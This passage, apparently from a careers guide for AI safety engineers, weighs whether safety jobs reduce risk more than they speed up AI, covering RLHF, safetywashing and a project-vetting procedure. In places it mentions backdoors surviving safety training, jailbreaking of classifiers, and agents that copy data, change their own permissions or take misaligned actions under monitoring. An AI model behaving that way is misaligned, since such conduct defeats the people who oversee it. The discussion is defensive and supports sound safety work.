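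By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a late-November interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October figures deserve more weight because they came from internal measurements, but the situation they describe is changing quickly.

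Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the forecast task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and much of an engineer's value may come from dealing with that mess.

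The best evidence that safety engineers are still needed comes from METR. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding, works best when a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether an evaluation measures the right danger. An engineer who decides what to test is therefore harder to replace with AI than one who writes code to a fixed specification.

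Employers similarly told MATS that senior engineers recognise and correct an agent's badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and build systems that someone later has to rewrite. AI may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak candidates, which would lower *b* for the strong ones. The employers also expected to need fewer junior engineers for routine technical work within two to five years.

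AI can also make each engineer more productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If AI raises the output of both the engineer and the runner-up by that much, and no work would get done while the post is empty, the gain of 0.44 becomes 0.79. The pilot used a single task with a measurable result, so the speed-up could be much smaller on work that requires more judgement.

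Extra productivity is worth most to an employer with useful work waiting. METR has far more promising projects than it can staff, so faster engineers could let it start more of them. A team that only has to keep one classifier running might respond to the same gain by hiring fewer people.

### How long the work will stay scarce

The value of engineering labour could change within an engineer's first year in a job. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted more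 than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast is about research, but an AI system that good could presumably do most software engineering too.

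If the short forecasts are right, a vacancy matters more than the earlier calculation suggested. The employer in that example needs eight months to find a replacement. If an engineer's work will be useful for only the next 12 months, the replacement covers four of them, and the gain rises from about 0.47 to 0.73. Short forecasts therefore favour employers that can put an engineer to work immediately and would otherwise have to wait for a replacement. They also make a high *f* more likely towards the end of the period, so the engineer should ask what the job will consist of in a year.

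### What to ask the employer

80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The best time is after an offer, when the question can no longer hurt the application. Some more specific questions make the answer easier to use:

- If I decline, will you make an offer to someone else from this round, search again, move a colleague into the post or drop the work?
- How long has the post been open, and how long did it take to fill the last one like it?
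- How many of the finalists would you have been happy to hire?
- Do you have a fixed number of posts, or could you hire both me and the next candidate?
- What is the team not doing now because nobody has time for it?
- How much of this could the present team do with AI agents, and who would check the results?
- What would I do differently from the other finalists?

If an employer has a strong runner-up who is ready to accept, *p* is perhaps 0.9. If it has already searched twice without success, *p* might be 0.2 or 0.3. If it would hire both candidates, *p* is close to zero while it has money and managers to spare. These are rough guesses, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower *p* to see whether the preferred job changes.

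Recruiters want candidates to accept, so they have a reason to make each one feel indispensable. Dates and past events are harder to embellish than opinions, so an engineer can look up when the job was first advertised and ask a future teammate what happened to the work while the post was empty. If the team managed without anyone for a year and can't name anything that went undone, the job probably matters less than the recruiter says, even if it was hard to fill.

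## Whether the work reduces risk more than it speeds up AI progress

An engineer who is hard to replace has a larger effect, but that effect may be harmful. Much safety work also makes AI systems more useful, and useful systems attract the customers and investors who pay for more powerful ones. People who debate this often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of Rogero's examples.

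### A safety method that helped to sell chatbots

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it do what a user asks. In RLHF, a later stage, people compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This can teach the model both to refuse to help with a weapon and to be a pleasant assistant that people will pay for.

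Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected simple RLHF to run into trouble eventually, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. The remedies he wanted to study needed the same techniques. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so he helped to get the basic version working first. To do this, his colleagues had to build a lot of infrastructure for language models.

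Critics say RLHF made AI products profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

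A reader named Oliver disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's design for ordinary users, its easy access, and earlier progress that the public hadn't noticed.

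Christiano and Oliver disagreed less once they gave numbers. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Oliver attributed at least half of that effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it.

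Another comment offered some evidence for Oliver's side. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically that the commenter considered it commercially unviable, and Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was a guess. The wide use of RLHF since then fits both views, because companies would have had good reason to develop such a valuable method themselves.

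Christiano conceded two points that matter more to an engineer than the dispute over ChatGPT. Most of the follow-up research he had hoped for needed much larger models than he expected, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He also thought there was a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models at all than by developing RLHF. That criticism applies to the people who built the training systems as much as to those who invented the method.

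### Which way each kind of engineering pushes

One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* suggests asking whether a project removes a bottleneck to more powerful AI. The expert's main example is work that makes training large models more efficient. Most safety engineering doesn't do this directly, but it can still help a company that does.

Security work most clearly reduces risk, because protecting model weights from theft limits the spread of dangerous systems and does little to help build the next one. The effect of sandboxing work is less clear, because a company can use the same isolated machines to test a dangerous agent or to train thousands of agents on coding tasks. An engineer who makes the machines faster may help with both.

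Monitoring reduces misuse, but it also lets a company sell to customers it might otherwise turn away. Another of the experts warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it encourages someone to deploy a model that was too risky before. Monitoring AI agents inside a company can have the same effect, because managers who can watch the agents may give them more research to do. Monitoring therefore does the most good at a company that would have deployed its AI without it, like the careless one Shlegeris imagines.

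Evaluation mostly produces information, which does little to make a model more capable, but developers can also use the tests to improve their models. A large set of realistic, automatically scored tasks is close to what they need for reinforcement learning, and good agent software makes any model more useful. An evaluator who keeps the tasks private and gives the results to people who can delay a release is probably reducing risk, but giving the tasks to a training team may increase it.

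One expert lists interpretability among the areas that plausibly advance both safety and capabilities, while another says only that it doesn't depend much on having stronger models. Whether it reduces risk more than it speeds up AI progress probably depends on who uses the tools. A tool for finding deception in a finished model has a clear safety use. But interpretability work for Anthropic's joint project with Pretraining, or for Goodfire's customers who want to train better models, could easily speed up AI progress.

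Work on shared infrastructure usually advances whatever its heaviest users are doing. If safety researchers account for a tenth of a computing cluster's use, about nine tenths of the benefit of any improvement goes to everyone else. Work on inference clearly advances capabilities, because it brings in revenue and speeds up reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate enormous numbers of answers during training. A tool built only for a safety team, such as one for inspecting a model's internals, counts as part of that team's research.

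These placings describe typical jobs, and a particular project can differ from its category.

### What the safetywashing study measured

It is easy to argue that almost any project helps with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to replace some of this argument with measurement by testing whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

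They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They arranged these in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, PC<sub>1</sub>. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total:

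capability score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*B* · PC<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, most of which had only been pretrained, it accounted for 78.3%.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings, around zero for unrelated ones, and −100% for opposite ones. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hardly distinct from a capability test. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

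| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to older kinds of misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used to study human oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Fairness in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
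| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. They also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues think safetywashing also happens less deliberately, when people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, or when researchers who want a grant describe ordinary work in terms the funder likes.

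The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, where *C* is the model's confidence and *P* its actual chance of being right at that level of confidence:

E[(*P* − *C*)²] + E[*P*(1 − *P*)].

The Brier score has two parts, one that measures calibration and another that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, whether or not it is well calibrated. Across chat models, the full score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration part alone had a 20.1% correlation. An engineer who uses the full score in a safety dashboard could therefore end up tracking mostly capability.

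### What a correlation cannot show

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary post by the study's authors, pointed out that newer models are more capable and have usually also had more safety training. Their better safety scores may come from that training. One author agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models one includes, but said they were a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models grow.

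The correlations also don't measure whether the work speeds up AI progress. A high correlation suggests that a larger model would have improved the score anyway, which makes extra work to raise it less valuable, but it doesn't show that the work brings larger models sooner. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that the work is harmless either, since a good defence against jailbreaks can make a product much easier to sell.

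The study doesn't cover some jobs. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and hidden backdoors because those areas lacked established benchmarks, so the results are of little use for judging interpretability work. They also didn't address diagnostic tests, which measure whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability and make up much of what evaluation engineers at METR and the AI Security Institute build.

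Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that won't go away as models become more capable. This is sensible for research that takes years, but a weakness that disappears in the next model can still do damage in the current one. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research priorities, but their data show only that verbal arguments predict correlations badly.

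### What later studies found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that a model's safety consists of several different properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how well they recognise harm that depends on context. A model can improve on one without improving on the others.

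Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when both dangerous and harmless records were counted, but 0.16 when only harmless ones were. For the first nine models, the correlation on harmless records had been 0.85. Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same company, which partly answers the objection about safety training. Within companies, the link between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero.

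Other results point in different directions:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's popularity ranking and its safety when given the chance to misuse dangerous tools.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents which follow instructions better are generally safer on long computer tasks.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points for capability and took 0.09 off the harm score, where higher is safer.
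- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, and that this reversed in Gemini 3.0.

Gains in capability can look like gains in safety, as *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) shows for models that plan physical actions. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but a separate measure of safety awareness rose only from 37.6% to 56.9%. The overall safety rate is roughly the product of the two. If half of a model's plans show proper caution and the share of workable plans rises from 20% to 90%, its safety rate rises from 10% to 45%, even though the model has become no more careful.

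Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to keep a risk below a fixed level as models grow. Canale models this as

*B*(*N*) = *aN*<sup>α</sup>,

where *N* is the size of the model and *B* the effort needed. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For one kind of attack on small classifiers, α was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much protective training. For false answers it was close to zero. The result for sycophancy was unclear. A deliberately planted backdoor was easy to remove when researchers knew its trigger, but survived general safety training in four of five model sizes. These were small experiments with open models, but they measure something closer to what an engineer needs to know, which is where the need for safety work will keep growing.

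### How much one engineer speeds up a company

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and its progress is proportional to their number. One more engineer then brings each year's work forward by

8,760 hours / 5,000 ≈ 1.75 hours.

How much harm this does depends on how the world would have used the time. Let *v* be the number of percentage points by which an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Let *r* be how far the whole frontier moves when this company moves. For a company with *n* employees, the cost of one engineer-year is

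*v* × *r* / *n*.

If an extra year lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and the frontier speeds up as much as the company does, the engineer's contribution to that speedup raises the chance by 2/5,000, or 0.0004 points. The engineer's safety work has to lower it by more than that to be worthwhile.

*r* is hard to estimate. It is near zero for a company that trails its rivals and doesn't influence them. It could exceed 1 for a leader whose progress frightens others into spending more, as Zarkesh believes Anthropic's did. 80,000 Hours adds that leaks and published ideas can speed up rivals, but that companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain may slow another. An unusually careful company might also reduce risk simply by being in the lead.

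This arithmetic helps with the earlier argument among Rogero's readers, who had no estimate of how much one engineer's work would hurt outside research. In their example, the engineer would do net harm if the nonprofits' chance of success fell by more than 0.0025 percentage points. At 1/5,000 of a year per engineer, and with *r* at 1, that would happen only if losing a whole year lowered that chance by more than 12.5 percentage points. Someone could believe that, but it is a strong claim.

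Under the same assumption, one more person in a safety field of 1,100 brings a year of the field's work forward by about 8 hours. Even a safety engineer who sped up their employer as much as an average employee would then do more good than harm, unless an hour of lost time did more than 4.5 times as much harm as an hour of safety progress did good. If the field has 2,000 people, that threshold falls to 2.5. One of the 80,000 Hours experts said this comparison could change their advice.

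There are good reasons to think 1.75 hours is too high. When the research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. More staff can't do much about that without more computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula in which research progress is proportional to

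labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>,

and research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. Under that formula, one engineer in 5,000 saves 1.75 × 0.55 × 2/3 ≈ 0.64 hours, or 39 minutes. The exponent for labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which gives 21 to 49 minutes. Even this may be generous, because the formula describes existing staff working faster, and Redwood Research considers that much more useful than hiring additional people.

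But the figure could also be far too low. Many of the 5,000 work in sales, law or support. If only 1,000 people determined the pace of research, one more would save nearly 9 hours a year. Individual effects also vary widely. Christiano's guess of a few tenths of a percent is at least ten times the average share of 0.02%. An infrastructure engineer can have an even larger effect by making everyone else faster. Olah claims that a systems researcher could make Anthropic 10% more efficient, which would save more than 36 days a year under the same proportional assumption.

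AI tools make the average even less informative. Epoch AI examined contributions to OpenAI's Codex software and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. An engineer's share of the work stays the same if everyone gains equally from the tools, but it grows if the engineer uses them much better than their colleagues do. According to METR (2026), many claims that AI is speeding up algorithmic progress are credible, but it is hard to tell by how much.

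An ordinary safety engineer probably speeds up AI progress unintentionally, but by little enough that a good project can outweigh it. Someone who makes training or inference more efficient for a whole company can't assume this, because their effect on progress may be larger than average.

### Whether work after pretraining still matters less

In its August 2024 guide, 80,000 Hours said that fine-tuning models and building applications were less likely than work on larger models to bring transformative AI sooner, because the quality of the next generation would depend more on scale, better data and better algorithms. It added that later-stage work still improves products, which attracts investment.

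That distinction is much less reliable in 2026. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has made models much better at coding, and better coding agents can help build the next model, including its pretraining systems. The 2024 guide mentioned a slower route, through sales and investment, but this one operates entirely within the company.

It is hard to find good public figures on how much each stage has contributed to recent progress. Redwood Research's split between algorithms and computing power doesn't show this, since both contribute before and after pretraining. The 2024 claim that a stronger pretrained model matters most may still be right. But an engineer can no longer assume that a job is harmless because it comes after pretraining.

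The type of work matters more than the stage. Building an appointment system on top of an existing model contributes little to AI progress beyond revenue. Building environments in which a model practises long programming or research tasks is capabilities work, even if a safeguards team does it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests falls between the two. It mainly changes how the model uses its existing abilities, but it may make the model easier to sell.

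### What the eleven experts disagree about

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published all 11 replies. Because it had picked people with a range of views, their reasons are more useful than the number on each side, which is weak evidence of opinion in the field.

The strongest opponents of work that speeds up AI think time is the scarcest resource. One describes a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, or 10 years afterwards, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI arrives. Those five years are enough to solve half of the problem. The other half needs ten years of work before AGI, and anyone who speeds up its arrival leaves less time for that work. Another opponent objects most to publishing advances or making AI look profitable,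 and advises people who need a job to find one where the research stays secret.

Experts also disagree about how much one person matters. One who sees little harm in capabilities work notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more adds only 1/6,000 to the field. Another argues that talent is extremely concentrated and that the best engineers account for a large part of total progress. On that view, a top engineer who moves from capabilities to safety both slows capabilities progress and speeds up safety progress.

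The 1/6,000 argument is weaker than it looks. That fraction of a year is about an hour and a half, similar to the earlier estimate, and whether losing that time is acceptable depends on what it would have been worth. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject the argument completely, but says it is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

Several of the more permissive experts value what the engineer gains from a capabilities job. One thinks the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities does harm. Another worries that these employees will come to think AI risk is overblown because their friends do, and would support taking the job only if they keep seeing people who are concerned about the risk. This expert would accept a capabilities job taken to lobby for safety only if the position was very senior.

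The expert with the most unusual reply puts trust between the leading companies above everything else. This expert would accept someone doing capabilities work if they could honestly lower one major company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. The expert thinks a 1% reduction would be enough, but 0.1% might not be. Few software engineers could achieve that. The expert advises anyone who can't judge whether they are improving trust to stay out of capabilities research.

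### Whether slowing now causes a faster jump later

Some of the experts, like Christiano, also doubt that delay is always good. Suppose companies stop improving their algorithms for several years while chip factories keep expanding. When work resumes, developers can use all the new computing power at once, and AI may improve much faster than it otherwise would have. People call this a hardware overhang. Low spending on training can have the same effect, because a company can then increase its budget very quickly. Christiano would prefer that the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending.

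The overhang argument assumes that computing power keeps growing during the delay. An agreement that also limited chips or large training runs would weaken it. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI used a version of the argument to defend rapid development while its chief executive was pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of computing power, which would worsen an overhang. That casts doubt on his sincerity, but the argument could still be correct.

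Christiano cared less about early delay because he expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of automated researchers in 2027 is even roughly right, that period has already begun, and the same reasoning now supports slowing down. An engineer who used this argument to justify a capabilities job in 2023 would need a different one today.

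## How to test whether a particular project reduces risk

The type of work is only a rough guide to whether a particular project reduces risk. For example, two engineers may both build monitoring for AI agents, but one system may stop a dangerous run while the other sends alerts that nobody reads. To tell them apart, an engineer needs each project's *theory of change*, a step-by-step account of how its output will change a decision or system and how that change will lower risk. Job adverts rarely include one, and candidates mostly see labels such as the team's name, the employer's mission and the job board that listed the post.

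### Why labels are weak evidence

A team can have several aims, and a candidate who reads only its name can miss some of them. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and also develops "the ideal persona" for Claude. An engineer there could spend a year on tests for deception or on how Claude comes across to users. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how AI affects people and uses the findings to improve the company's models and products.

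A mission statement is even less informative, because it applies to every job at a company and so can't help an engineer choose between two of them.

80,000 Hours runs a well-known job board, and many readers took a listing as a sign that the job did good. In an online discussion of software careers, the person who led the board explained that it listed several technical jobs, including some in AI capabilities and cybersecurity, mainly for career capital, in the hope that people would later use the experience to help more directly. One reader asked the board to say so in each listing, arguing that people are already tempted to work on capabilities if someone calls the work safe. Another urged engineers not to take capabilities jobs and doubted that anyone in a ground-level engineering job could make a company doing that work safer.

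The board's policy was defensible, because a job can be worth listing for the skills it teaches. But a listing could mean either that the job reduced risk or that it taught useful skills, and readers couldn't tell which. An engineer who finds a job this way can't conclude from the listing alone that the work reduces risk.

### The procedure

The following steps take an evening and one or two conversations with the employer. Before accepting the job, the engineer should:

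1. Name the harm, and the link in the risk pathway that the project should break.
2. Name the person or system that will behave differently because of the project's output.
3. Ask whether the employer would fund the work if nobody feared that harm.
4. Ask for a past decision that such work altered.
5. Write down what finding would show that the project isn't working, and by what date.

After six months, the engineer should check who uses the output, what has happened as a result, and where their own time went.

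### From a harm to someone's decision

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from general risk analysis that helps with the first step:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope.

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so the formula isn't meant for calculation. In the paper's example of a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from any town reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Suppose the harm is a model attacking outside computers during a test. Training the model to be less reckless reduces the hazard, isolating the test machines reduces exposure, and fixing weaknesses in the outside computers reduces vulnerability. A quick way to stop the model helps people cope. If an engineer can't connect a project with any of these four factors, it probably serves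 another goal.

This step can be too strict. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call it simplistic to require that all safety work reduce a risk directly, because accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes. Making a safety feature cheaper or giving a safety team more computing power can prevent accidents without breaking any single link. Someone who speeds up an evaluation platform contributes like this, and can name the factor their work improves rather than a link it breaks.

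This test can also be too lenient, since a clever person can invent a pathway to lower risk for almost any project. Some researchers distrust this kind of reasoning altogether. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert which activity would reduce existential risk most, by what theory of change, and whether it could backfire. Richard Ngo replied that he could make up such theories but mostly tried not to. He thinks understanding helps in ways that people can't predict, and that plans in science constantly fail. A handful of the experts thought people in AI safety generally spend too much time on theories of change.

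Ajeya Cotra gave a different reason to tolerate some work that speeds up AI progress. She opposed work that adds only raw power, but supported work that also greatly improves people's understanding or control of AI. She compared such work to clearing fog for people driving through a landscape full of spikes and gold. They will drive faster once they can see, but in the fog they would have hit the spikes anyway.

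Ngo's objection is persuasive for basic research, where a strict test would reject many projects that later turn out well. Most software jobs are easier to assess. An engineer who builds a tool for interpretability researchers may not know what they will discover, but can find out which researchers want the tool and what it would let them do that they can't do now.

Company policies are a good place to look for the decision that an evaluation informs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting development and timelines for required evaluations. An engineer can look up which of these conditions a particular test informs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier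 training run that uses reinforcement learning. The people who review these documents would be likely users of monitoring data, so a candidate should ask who they are and whether they have ever sent a document back.

A project's output can also change a system directly. For example, a classifier can block a request without anyone meeting to approve it, so it keeps working when managers are busy or sceptical, unless somebody turns it off.

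### Whether the employer would fund it anyway

An engineer can quickly spot work that serves another goal by asking who would pay for it if nobody feared catastrophic harm from AI. A company would build fraud detection and keep its servers running even if AI posed no catastrophic risk, but it probably wouldn't pay for tests of whether a model hides its intentions from its trainers.

A project can reduce risk even if it also meets commercial demand. Customers want their data protected, for example, and some of the same security work protects model weights from theft. Demand can also make a safeguard last, because the company has no reason to cut it in a bad year. Carlsmith warns about plans that need a company to make great sacrifices, which is a reason to favour projects that customers also want.

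An engineer can learn more by asking where satisfying customers and preventing the feared harm require different things. Business customers want a filter that rarely interrupts legitimate work, but catching a rare request for help with a pathogen may require more false alarms than they would like. If a safety team sets the filter's threshold and sometimes overrules the sales team, the project achieves something that customer demand alone wouldn't.

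Legal requirements also make it harder to tell whether a project reduces risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes the practices that go beyond the law in a separate document. A company has to do legally required work whatever its managers believe, so the work is more secure but depends less on any individual engineer. The legislators may well have wanted to prevent the same harm as the engineer.

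A lack of commercial demand can mislead too, because companies also fund research to improve their reputation or recruitment, and the results may go unused.

### A past decision and a future failure

An engineer can find out whether anyone uses a project's results by asking the team for a past decision that those results changed, such as postponing a release, changing a training run, or suspending an outside partner's access until a fault was fixed. It also helps to ask what the company would have done if the result had been the opposite, because people tend to credit a test with a decision they had already made.

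A new team won't have an example of its work changing something, and an established team may have to keep its examples confidential. A test may also work properly and change nothing because it finds no danger. In those cases, the candidate can ask what result would lead to a change and who has agreed to that.

The engineer should then do the same for the project itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give an example. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined participants in the company's public reward programme at attacking classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, promised a report comparing the two sets of findings, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success.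 It declared the goal complete on 6 October, after a comparison with reward programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

An outsider can check the result against the wording of this goal, which wouldn't be possible with a promise to "strengthen red-teaming". But Anthropic judged its own result, and finding more jailbreaks reduces risk only if someone then fixes the classifiers.

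For many projects the criterion can be a number. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *p*).

An engineer building a monitor to catch dangerous runs might write that the project has failed if, by June, the monitor catches fewer than 99% of the attacks that colleagues plant, or raises so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Out of 1,000 dangerous runs, a monitor that catches 99% misses 10, while one that catches 90% misses 100. Planted attacks only cover what the colleagues thought of, so a high score is weaker evidence that the monitor works than a low score is that it doesn't. An ambitious project can fail without having been a mistake, so the engineer has good reason to record at the start how confident they are of success, as Anthropic did.

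### A written checklist

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a set of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. An engineer can adapt most of them to a job. The answers below are for an imaginary service that monitors AI agents inside a company.

| Question, adapted from the sheet | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which hazards or failures does the work affect directly? | An agent copies data or changes its own permissions, and nobody notices. |
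| Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Investigations get cheaper because the records are complete. |
| In what scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | Staff catch an agent that is preparing an attack on a power grid. |
| Do the results depend on strong assumptions, or on tests with weak models? | So far the team has tried it only on last year's model. |
| Does it depend on people being reliable? | Yes. Someone has to read the alerts at night. |
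| Does it cost much in capability or revenue? | It slows agents by about 2%, so managers will probably keep it. |
| How could it speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer? | Managers may trust the agents with more research. |
| Does it help with general goals such as efficiency or planning? | The records would also be useful for training better agents. |

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a safety method reduces a model's usefulness, because competition will probably discourage companies from adopting one that does unless a regulation requires it. One of their examples is adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered pictures. It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training more expensive, and most classifiers in use aren't trained this way.

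Another worked example is more relevant to software engineers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and others had built a set of text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they changed a widely used software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 faster. On the sheet, they listed this change as the way their project had helped capabilities research, but they considered the effect small because other tools already offered similar speed. The research idea had nothing to do with capabilities, so a reviewer who ignored the supporting code would have missed the side effect.

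The sheet has no scoring system, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. Nearly all infrastructure would get a "yes" to the question about general goals, so that question works best as a reminder to work out which teams benefit. People fill in the sheet about their own work, and all five worked examples are papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika believe reduce risk. A colleague who doubts the project would probably give more useful answers to the question about harm. Because the sheet is for research papers, it leaves out who will use the output and what would count as failure, so it can only supplement the procedure.

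### Six months later

Usage is the easiest thing to check. An engineer can look at who opened the dashboard or ran the test suite, and what they did next. The number of users can mislead, since a tool may be popular with product teams for reasons unrelated to risk, and a tool with only one user can still reduce risk if that person decides on releases.

A team can check a project's results by replaying old failures. OpenAI ran a new monitoring system on a small set of internal situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. A replay is quick and gives a clear comparison, but the builders usually know the old cases, so it should also include some they haven't seen.

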